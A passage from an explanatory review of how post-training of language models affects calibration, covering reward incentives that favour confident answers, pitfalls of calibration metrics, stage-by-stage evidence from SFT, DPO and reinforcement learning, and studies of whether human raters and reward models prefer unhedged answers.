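One way it could get worse is concentration. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, A with a 70% chance of being right and B with a 30% chance, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model writes A with probability x, its expected reward is

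0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x,

which is highest at x = 1. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A toward 100%, although the reward is perfectly accurate and A's chance of being right is still 70%. The conflict arises because a token probability has two roles. It can serve as an estimate, but it also determines what the model writes, and the reward depends only on what the model writes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues, who call a similar effect "preference collapse": the model comes to neglect alternative answers that might be correct.

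The same reward gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. A right answer earns 1 whether the model claims 60% or 99% confidence, and "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks score answers this way, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this as one reason current training encourages confident guessing.

The closest counterparts in betting are explanations in which the odds are wrong even though some bettors know the true chances. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe one that goes back to Rufus Isaacs in 1953. A single large bettor knows that horse A has a 75% chance of winning, and other people have bet $50 on each of the two horses. Each dollar the bettor adds lowers the payout on all the earlier ones, so the most profitable stake, if there is no track take, is about $37. Horse A's market probability stops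 at 63%, because pushing it to 75% would wipe out the profit. In betting, as in model training, maximizing a payoff can produce a number that is a poor estimate of the probability.

Training could also damage the estimate itself. Post-training changes the same weights that determine how well a model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. The mildest damage would be a uniform shift, such as an estimate that is always ten points too high. Losing the distinction between the questions would be worse, because no lookup table could restore it. Under concentration, by contrast, the token probability of an answer may be useless while a good estimate remains elsewhere in the network.

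### The question and the measurement

A model's confidence may also depend on how the researcher asks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) was about 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Post-training can make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 responded more to paraphrases of a question than its base model did. Training can therefore produce a format effect even if the model's underlying estimate has not changed.

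A perfectly calibrated model can still show a calibration gap when measured. ECE adds up absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, so random variation increases it. If such a model gives 70% confidence to 100 answers, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by nearly 4 percentage points on average. With 25 answers, the average difference is about 7 points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this statistical bias among ECE's main weaknesses.

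Noise in the confidence itself is more misleading. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question in a set, but the method of extracting its confidence randomly returns 60% half the time and 80% the other half. The answers in both groups are right 70% of the time, so the diagram shows underconfidence at 60% and overconfidence at 80%. The ECE is 0.10, even though the average reading is exactly right.

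Whether a model appears miscalibrated also depends on how confidence is defined. Nakkiran and colleagues had models answer each question 50 times and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. When base models reasoned step by step about grade-school math problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share was often well below 100%, so the models appeared underconfident. If the share is 60% and the most common answer is always right, then 60% is 40 points too low as a forecast for that answer, but accurate as a forecast for a single answer drawn at random.

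Betting researchers face a similar problem with the track take. With a take of 20%, odds of 4/1 imply a chance of 16%, not 20%, and 16% is close to how often such horses win. Snowberg and Wolfers adjust for the take in each race and report similar conclusions without the adjustment. Noise may also have a counterpart in betting, as *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) argues that the favorite-longshot bias may arise because the market keeps bets fair when estimates of the horses' chances are noisy.

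### Two models with the same calibration curve

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's stated confidence depends on whether it has a good internal sense of its uncertainty and whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. A little algebra shows that a calibration curve cannot distinguish a problem with one from a problem with the other.

Take a model that knows its chance p of being right on each question and reports a confidence r. (Here r is the report, not a reward model's score.) Suppose training rewards it with a Brier score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, plus a bonus of b per unit of reported confidence. The reward is −(1 − r)² + br for a right answer and −r² + br for a wrong one. Using the earlier result for the Brier score, the expected reward is

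−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + br.

The slope of this expression in r is −2(r − p) + b, which is zero at

r = p + b/2.

This is the best report, unless it exceeds 1, in which case the model reports 1. With p = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the best report is 0.8, which has an expected reward of −0.06. The honest report of 0.7 and a higher report of 0.9 each have an expected reward of −0.07.

A second model receives no bonus and reports its internal estimate honestly, but that estimate is distorted. When its true chance of being right is p, its estimate is p + 0.1, capped at 1. Like the first model, it reports 80% on questions where it is right 70% of the time. If the two models are equally likely to be right on each question, they give the same report on every question. Their calibration curves, ECE, signed gap, Brier score and AUROC are then the same too. These all depend only on the reports and on which answers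 are right, so collecting more answers would not help distinguish the models.

The curve also doesn't show how much each cause contributes. If a model's estimate is too high by d and it also receives the bonus, it reports p + d + b/2. A gap of ten points could come from the bonus alone, from the distortion alone, or from both, with five points from each.

The equivalence holds even when the gap varies across confidence levels. Suppose a distorted model's reports follow any curve that always rises with the true chance, and let p(r) be the true chance at which it reports r. An undistorted model gives the same reports if its bonus has a slope of 2(r − p(r)) at each r. For example, a bonus of (r − 0.5)²/3, which rewards reports further from 50% in either direction, makes an undistorted model report 80% when the true chance is 70%, and 20% when it is 30%. Both accounts can therefore fit any such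 curve, like the two main explanations of the betting odds.

Economists have studied similar incentives in human forecasters. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, they may exaggerate the chance of rain even under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Their incentive depends on the net score, which is the official score plus whatever they gain from the decision. The mayor can restore honesty by adjusting the payment to offset that gain, but only if the mayor knows how large it is.

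Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give the corresponding condition for language models. Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer and g(r) the reward for a wrong one. For honesty to be the best policy, a small increase in confidence must bring no expected gain when the report is already honest:

p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0, for every p.

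Under the Brier score, the two terms are 2p(1 − p) and −2p(1 − p), so they cancel. With the bonus, the sum is b, so a model that reports its confidence honestly can always gain by reporting a higher value.

The other causes can produce the same point on the curve. A prompt could raise a model's stated confidence from a well-calibrated 70% to 80%. The answer key could also be faulty. If a model reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but the key marks one in eight of its right answers wrong, its measured accuracy is 70%.

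*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result of this kind. Suppose an observer knows everything a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's goals. Someone who always bets on the longest odds might want long odds and pursue them competently, or might want short odds and choose as badly as possible. Any behavior fits any goal if we assume the right kind of irrationality. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd explanations are at least as simple as the sensible ones. The paper concludes that the observer needs assumptions that behavior alone cannot supply.

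The cause of miscalibration is easier to diagnose in language models, because researchers can look inside the network for an estimate of whether an answer is correct, and developers can change the reward and retrain the model. But both methods need evidence beyond a calibration curve.

### Where the comparison with betting breaks down

The most obvious difference is that the favorite-longshot bias pulls probabilities toward the middle, while overconfidence pushes them toward the extremes. In most of the two-horse betting models that Ottaviani and Sørensen survey, a favorite's market probability lies between 50% and its true chance. An overconfident language model that gives 90% to an answer that is right 70% of the time leaves only 10% for alternatives that are right 30% of the time, so it overrates the favorite and underrates the longshots. Bettors' tendency to overestimate small probabilities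 therefore can't simply be used to explain overconfidence in language models, because a model with that tendency would be underconfident in its preferred answer.

Neither bettors nor models always err in the same direction. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier studies found a reverse favorite-longshot bias in moneyline bets on American baseball and ice hockey. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four commercial assistants forecast all 104 matches, and all four were underconfident in the outcome they considered most likely.

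This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because favorites did unusually well. Teams with about a 62% chance of winning, according to the betting odds, won 78% of their matches. The assistants also chose the same outcome in 92% of the matches, so they hardly count as four independent tests. Ding and colleagues mention the favorite-longshot bias as a known feature of betting odds, but they don't use it to explain the assistants' errors.

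A language model is also a single trained system, so Ali's explanation, which depends on bettors disagreeing with one another, has no direct counterpart inside it. The explanation is more relevant to the raters, whose choices the reward model pools. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a result by Charles Manski that prices do not uniquely identify traders' average belief when their beliefs or attitudes to risk differ. Pooled ratings are ambiguous in a similar way. If raters choose the confident version of an answer 73% of the time, each rater may moderately prefer it, or 46% of them may always choose it while the rest choose at random. A reward model fitted to these choices learns the same 1-point advantage for the confident version in both cases.

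The payoffs also come at different times. Bettors respond to money they might still win, so changing the payoffs can change their bets the same day. A model is rewarded only during training. Saying that it "maximizes" a score plus a bonus is shorthand for training having shaped it to give the reports that were rewarded most. It will keep giving them after the bonus is gone, at least until further training changes its behavior.

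Because training is never perfect, a model may also systematically miss the report that would earn the most reward. Tan and colleagues designed several rewards under which honesty earns the most on average, but a small overstatement is penalized less than an equally small understatement. Models trained with these rewards in their experiments tended to be more overconfident than models trained with rewards that were more lenient toward understatement. Overconfidence therefore doesn't prove that the reward favored it over honesty.

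## Does calibration get worse after post-training, and at which stage?

On questions with known answers, most of the models that researchers have compared are less well calibrated after post-training than before it, mainly because they become overconfident. Researchers agree less about which stage is responsible. Some studies point to supervised fine-tuning and others to preference training, and in the most detailed stage-by-stage data, every stage has some effect. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, because the comparison requires the base model, which companies seldom release for their commercial assistants.

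### The first comparisons

The best-known result is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the base model had an ECE of 0.007, close to perfect, and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. OpenAI also reported that the two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams it tried, so a change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the worse calibration.

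OpenAI computed the ECE of 0.074 from the model's probabilities for all four options, not only the one it chose, which roughly halves the figure. Suppose a model gives 95% to its chosen option and is right 75% of the time, so its confidence in that option is 20 points too high. The other three options share the remaining 5%, about 1.7% each, but each is right 8.3% of the time on average, so the model's confidence in them is 6.7 points too low. The ECE over all four options is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10, half the 0.20 for the chosen option alone. By the same arithmetic, 0.074 would correspond to overconfidence of about 15 points in the chosen answers.

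OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4 and gave no calibration figures for the intermediate stages of post-training. The diagrams therefore show that post-training harmed calibration, but not which part of it was responsible.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) examined whether a post-trained model with poorly calibrated token probabilities can still state a sensible confidence. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the chat version of Llama 2 70B on three sets of short-answer questions. Most of these models didn't reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer. They compared this estimate with the probability the model stated when asked.

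GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than the estimate from repeated answers on all three sets. The ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia, from 0.219 to 0.201 on science questions, and from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. (Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average squared error, so it may not be comparable with the values in other studies.) When they asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each, the ECE fell further on science questions, to 0.056, and on TruthfulQA, to 0.198. Claude 1 was an exception, as its stated confidence was less well calibrated than the estimate from repeated answers on science questions and TruthfulQA.

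Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in post-trained models. They had no figures for the base models' stated confidence, so their results don't show whether post-training made its calibration worse. In their one before-and-after comparison, RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B themselves to separate the stages. They used one of two collections of instructions and answers. The first, Alpaca, contains 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written ones. The second consists of 11,000 examples from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. When comparing the two collections, they used equal numbers of examples from each. They then measured calibration on ordinary text, on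 names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU.

Fine-tuning generally harmed calibration on all three tasks. Alpaca harmed it more than OpenAssistant did, and more passes through the data usually made it worse. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration worsened quickly after that. Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model for three passes and found that calibration did not get significantly worse.

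Fine-tuning can harm calibration even though it uses the same logarithmic score as pretraining, because that score rewards accurate probabilities only on the text the model is trained on. A model trained several times on a small dataset can become very confident about examples it has memorized, and this confidence may carry over to new questions. Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant, which Zhu and colleagues suggest is because its examples are more alike.

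The RLHF result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the fine-tuning experiments, calibration suffered much less with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, and the RLHF stage also used LoRA. The reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings instead of human choices, and the model's calibration was already damaged before RLHF began. This fairly mild form of RLHF did little extra harm, but ordinary RLHF might do more to a model that starts out well calibrated.

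### Six recent models with and without the chat template

A chat template is the markup that divides a conversation into the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Base models normally take plain text, so researchers who compare a base model with its chat version often change the prompt format as well as the weights. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing each chat model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own template. The table shows the ECE of token probabilities on MMLU.

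| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, the change in weights added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE and the template added 2.7, but the split varied a lot between families. For the two Llama models, the template added about as much to the ECE as the new weights did, while for Qwen3 4B it added almost nothing. In each family, calibration worsened more in the smaller model than in the larger one.

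Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the change in weights "instruction tuning", but they tested finished chat models, so the figure covers every stage of post-training.

Accuracy rose from 68.1% for the base models to 71.8% after post-training and 72.9% with the template. This rise can't easily explain the higher ECE, because a model that becomes more accurate while its confidence stays the same should become less overconfident. The average Brier score, which improves with accuracy, also got worse, from 0.153 to 0.217 and then 0.232. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. With the plain prompt it was right 57% of the time, and if its ECE was due entirely to overconfidence, its average confidence was about 95%.

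A stricter comparison would include only questions that both versions answered the same way. Post-training changes some answers, and the average gap mixes confidence in those with confidence in answers that stayed the same.

These ECE values seem to cover only the chosen answer, although the paper describes them as covering all four options, like OpenAI's. If the four probabilities add up to 100%, a model that is always certain of its choice and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.21 across all four options. Gemma 3 4B, with 58% accuracy, has twice that. If the values do cover only the chosen answer, we need to double the GPT-4 figures before comparing them with these. The comparison between the three columns doesn't depend on this.

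Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the test with three other ways of reading confidence, this time asking about each of the four options in turn. These are the averages over the six models, with the token probabilities repeated from above:

| Confidence signal | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
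| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

With the same plain prompt, every post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base model on every signal. The template's effect was less consistent, lowering ECE for three of the six models with P(True). The base models' stated confidence was already poor, which is unsurprising because their training had not taught them to answer questions about their confidence. This makes the "before" figures in the last two rows hard to interpret.

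Stated percentages did much worse than token probabilities here, although Tian and colleagues had found them better. The results may differ partly because Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's own answer, which was often right. Giving high confidence to every answer lowers a model's score less on that test than on one that also covers the three wrong options.

### Which stage does the damage?

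Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO.

Zhu and colleagues had concluded that fine-tuning harms calibration and preference training adds little further harm, nearly the opposite of what Nakkiran and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and data, but their choice of confidence signal may also matter. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers with the same meaning, whereas Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a particular token. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write in one style, which can raise the probability of a particular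 wording without raising the model's confidence in the fact.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a longer training sequence, that of Tülu 3, whose developers started from Llama 3.1 8B and applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. At each stage, Huang and colleagues asked the model 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers it gave with at least 95% confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

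Confident errors rose from 63 to 852, but the model also gave many more confident answers that were right, and calibration depends on the share of confident answers that are right. In the table below, the third column comes from the percentages in the paper, and the last is calculated from the other two.

| Tülu 3 stage | Confident wrong answers | Confident right answers (approx.) | Share wrong |
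|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 1,450 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 2,950 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 4,740 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 852 | 5,480 | 13% |

Calibration got worse after post-training. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, though this is a much smaller deterioration than the raw count of confident errors suggests. DPO added the most confident errors, 363, but fine-tuning raised the share that were wrong slightly more than DPO did. The last stage raised that share the least, but it didn't reverse the earlier increases.

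Confidence in the table is a geometric mean of token probabilities, not the probability of the whole answer, so the last column shouldn't be compared directly with 5%, the most that a calibrated model should get wrong at 95% confidence. The answers were about three tokens long, and three tokens at 95% each give the whole answer a probability of only 86%. An error rate of 13% could therefore be compatible with calibrated probabilities for whole answers. The table is better evidence that calibration got worse than of how good it was before or after, because answers stayed about the same length while the same level of confidence became a weaker sign of being right.

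Answer length distorted the count of confident errors more in a second sequence, based on Mistral 7B. The count went from 186 in the base model to 13 after fine-tuning, then to 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 came from longer answers, not from reduced overconfidence. The fine-tuned model had started answering in sentences of ten or more tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have many plausible substitutes, which pulls the average token probability below the 95% threshold. Only about 93 of its answers were above that threshold.

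Huang and colleagues therefore also looked at the probabilities for the first token of the answer, which don't depend on length. They measured the spread of these probabilities by their entropy. In the Tülu 3 base model, the entropy matched that of an even choice between about 38 tokens. The equivalent number fell to 17 after fine-tuning, 9 after DPO and 7 after reinforcement learning. A model that had learned more facts would also spread its probability over fewer tokens, so this drop alone doesn't show that calibration got worse. Together with the rising share of errors, though, it suggests that confidence grew faster than knowledge.

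The exact figures need some caution because they vary within the paper. The Llama 3.1 8B base model made 63 confident errors in this comparison, but 38 in the main results and 23 in a breakdown by question set. Its accuracy is about ten points higher than that of Meta's released chat version in the main results, but more than ten points lower in the breakdown. All three sets of results show many more confident errors after post-training, so the direction of the change seems more reliable than its size.

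Huang and colleagues also tested the chat template, and conclude that the new weights account for most of the increase in confident errors. Their own counts suggest a larger role for the format:

| Model | Base | Chat version, plain prompt | Chat version, chat template | Part of the increase that disappears without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 85% |
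| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 66% |

On MMLU, by contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could attribute only about a sixth of the increase in ECE to the template. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter in either format, while on open questions the template can change the whole wording of the answer, and therefore the token probabilities. Huang and colleagues' prompts also differed in that those for the base models included two sample questions with answers, while the plain prompts for the chat models included none.

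In the last stage of Tülu 3, software checks the answers and human raters have no direct role. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training more closely in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, although they started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. They trained three versions of it on the same mathematics problems. They trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, the second by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the probabilities the larger model gives each token.

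Li and colleagues measured the model's confidence by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. They first measured this before the model began to reason and checked whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They then averaged it over each finished solution. If this average is informative, a vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions should beat a vote among all of them.

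| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the best one after it. The AUROC before reasoning was 0.32, which is below chance, so the model was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. This may not be a serious concern, because the signal at that point reflects only the model's confidence in the first token of its solution, which may have little to do with whether the solution will work.

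On-policy distillation had almost the reverse effect. Its early readings were the most useful of the four, but later in the reasoning the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones, at least on the competition problems that Li and colleagues examined in detail. Reinforcement learning would have looked beneficial and distillation harmful if they had measured only at the end, and the opposite if they had measured only at the start.

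These results measure discrimination, not calibration, and they cover only mathematics and one starting model. Still, they are evidence against describing a stage as simply damaging or improving "the model's confidence".

### Does post-training always push in the same direction?

If post-training taught every model to sound surer of everything, stated probabilities should rise across the board. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested something close to this. They wrote 60 short scenarios with uncertain outcomes, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked models for the probability that the student would pass and, in a separate question, for the probability that the student would fail. The two should add up to 100%. The difference is the Skew:

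Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

In one run, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, a Skew of −8. A model's score is its average Skew over all scenarios. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. When a scenario stated the probability outright, the models repeated it correctly and the average Skew was zero.

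They compared eleven base models with their chat versions.

| Model | Base | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
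| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the developers' training recipes explain the difference, for example because Llama's rewards put more weight on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this. The models within a family probably share much of their training, so the nine results are closer to two independent observations than to nine. Some of the base figures are also unreliable, because only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models and 11% of those from the Mistral base model were in a usable format.

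Skew measures whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite are too high or too low in total, not how hopeful the model is, so the names "optimistic" and "pessimistic" can mislead. A model that gives a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure has a Skew of zero, even if the true chances are even. A model that gives 60% to whatever it is asked about has a Skew of +20, although it favors neither outcome. GPT-5.4 mini comes close to this second case, with an average probability of about 57% for good outcomes and 56% for bad ones, for a Skew of +13.

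Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw a similar inconsistency in their multiple-choice test. On average, the confidences that models reported in the four options added up to between 135% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked.

A change in Skew also isn't necessarily a loss of calibration. The scenarios are invented, so there is no real outcome, such as whether the student passed, to compare the probabilities with. We can only check whether each pair of probabilities became more consistent. By that standard, post-training helped five of the eleven models, whose scores moved closer to zero, and hurt the other six. Llama 3.2 1B's total went from 34 points too low to 7 points too high, a large upward shift but also an improvement.

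Cho and Koshiyama's result is evidence against the idea that post-training raises every probability a model states, but not against the finding that models become overconfident in their answers to factual questions. On such questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher calibration error in both the Llama and Qwen families. The same training could easily make a model more confident in its own answers but more cautious about predicting whether a stranger will pass an exam.

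Forecasts of real events combine the advantages of the two kinds of test, since the events are uncertain in advance and their outcomes are known later. The evidence so far hints at caution more than overconfidence. A 2023 paper, quoted in a comment on the blog post *are language models good at making predictions*, compared GPT-4 with a crowd of human forecasters on 23 questions. GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, and the crowd's was 0.07. Another commenter, Gwern, noticed that GPT-4's forecasts clustered around 60% and suspected that its training had made it noncommittal.

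The Brier score alone can't show whether that suspicion is right. A forecaster who always gives 60% to the likelier outcome and is right 80% of the time is badly underconfident, but has almost the same score (0.20) as a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gives 72% and is right 72% of the time. The four assistants that Ding and colleagues tested on World Cup matches were clearly underconfident, but favorites did unusually well in that tournament. Neither study included base models, so even if today's assistants do hedge too much about the future, we can't tell whether they acquired the habit in post-training or already had it.

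## Do human raters and reward models favor confident answers?

Human raters tend to prefer answers that don't hedge, though they don't clearly favor emphatic ones. Reward models also score hedged answers lower, often by enough that a confident wrong answer outscores a hedged correct one. However, AI models used in place of human raters sometimes favor hedging. It is unclear why people prefer unhedged answers. They sometimes mistake confidence for correctness, but existing studies don't show whether they would still prefer confident wording if they could check the answers.

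### What do raters choose?

*Relying on the Unreliable* counted hedges ("I think", "maybe") and emphatic phrases ("I'm certain") in four public datasets of preference judgments. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% versus 2.72%).

Hedged and emphatic wording are both roughly a tenth more common in rejected answers, so these totals barely distinguish them. Pairs that compare one kind of wording directly with another are more informative. Raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

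These preferences are small. A 9% advantage means raters picked the plain answer in between 52% and 55% of pairs, depending on whether the figure is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. The answers in a pair also differed in content, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not every choice came from a person.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, controlled the wording more directly by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers rated the summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. As in the preference data, they penalized sounding unsure more than they rewarded sounding sure. The cautious answers got the lowest ratings, while the assertive ones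 scored only slightly higher than answers written without either instruction.

Besides adding hedges, the cautious instruction raised the share of requests that the models refused from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals from their analysis, but the remaining answers may also have been less useful. Across all the answers, quality ratings correlated with assertiveness ratings at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, because good answers may strike people as more assertive.

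### Do raters like confidence or trust it?

Raters who like confident wording and raters who mistake it for a sign of correctness should choose differently only if they can check the answers. Suppose the rater in the earlier example, who picks the confident version of an answer 73% of the time, now gets an answer key. A rater who had only taken confidence as a sign of correctness should now pick each version half the time, while one who simply likes confident wording would still pick the confident version 73% of the time.

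If raters chose the confident version of an answer they knew was wrong, that would be strong evidence that they like confidence for its own sake, because the hedged version is less misleading. The same choice would be weaker evidence if they knew the answer was right, because they would then have a good reason to prefer it without a hedge.

There is good evidence that raters misjudge factual accuracy. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group of crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers than in others. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

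Taste may have contributed to this misjudgment. Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some answers to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated these as less factual, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. If people tend to see errors in answers they dislike, those who dislike hedging could rate hedged answers as less accurate. An answer key would still remove that part of the effect, but the two causes are less separate than the simple example suggests.

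Other experiments show that people use wording as evidence when they have no other evidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* asked 25 participants about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They could rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time after an emphatic opening and about as often after a plain one, but only about 10% after a hedge. An answer without a hedge already sounded confident to them, which may be why emphasis adds so little.

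Trusting confident wording can be reasonable. In a second version of the game, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. One group played with an overconfident AI, whose emphatic answers were right only 66% of the time in the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on 81% of them. Relying on all of them would have earned an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points per answer, compared with zero for looking them all up, though the paper calls the participants' behavior overreliance.

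The weight people give to a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to bilingual speakers. Those who spoke Japanese and English were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more routine in Japanese, so it may be weaker evidence of doubt. A preference dataset collected in English may therefore exaggerate how strongly raters working in other languages would react to similar hedges.

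*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when people can check an AI's answers. An AI had to pick out the puzzle piece that a person described, and 210 participants read the transcripts and decided whether to accept its choices. Those who saw only the AI's original messages accepted 78% of the wrong choices and 79% of the right ones, so they couldn't tell right from wrong. A second group, who could also see the puzzle board, accepted 30% of the wrong choices and 65% of the right ones, although they thought the AI sounded almost as confident (83 out of 100, compared with 86 in the first group).

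Other groups couldn't see the board but got a precise description of the chosen piece. When the researchers added hedges to some of the wrong choices, acceptance of those choices fell from 59% to 34%. They also added hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high, though that uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. Thirteen of these hedges were on right choices, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Rewarding the AI for acceptance would therefore have discouraged it from hedging, even when it was wrong.

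The experiment can't rule out a preference for confident wording, because participants judged whether a choice was correct, not which message they preferred. The participants who could see the board read only the original messages, so we don't know whether hedging would still have affected their judgments. A fuller test would vary the hedging and the view of the board independently, and ask participants which message they preferred as well as whether the choice was correct.

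### Can a reward model predict raters well and still miss the truth?

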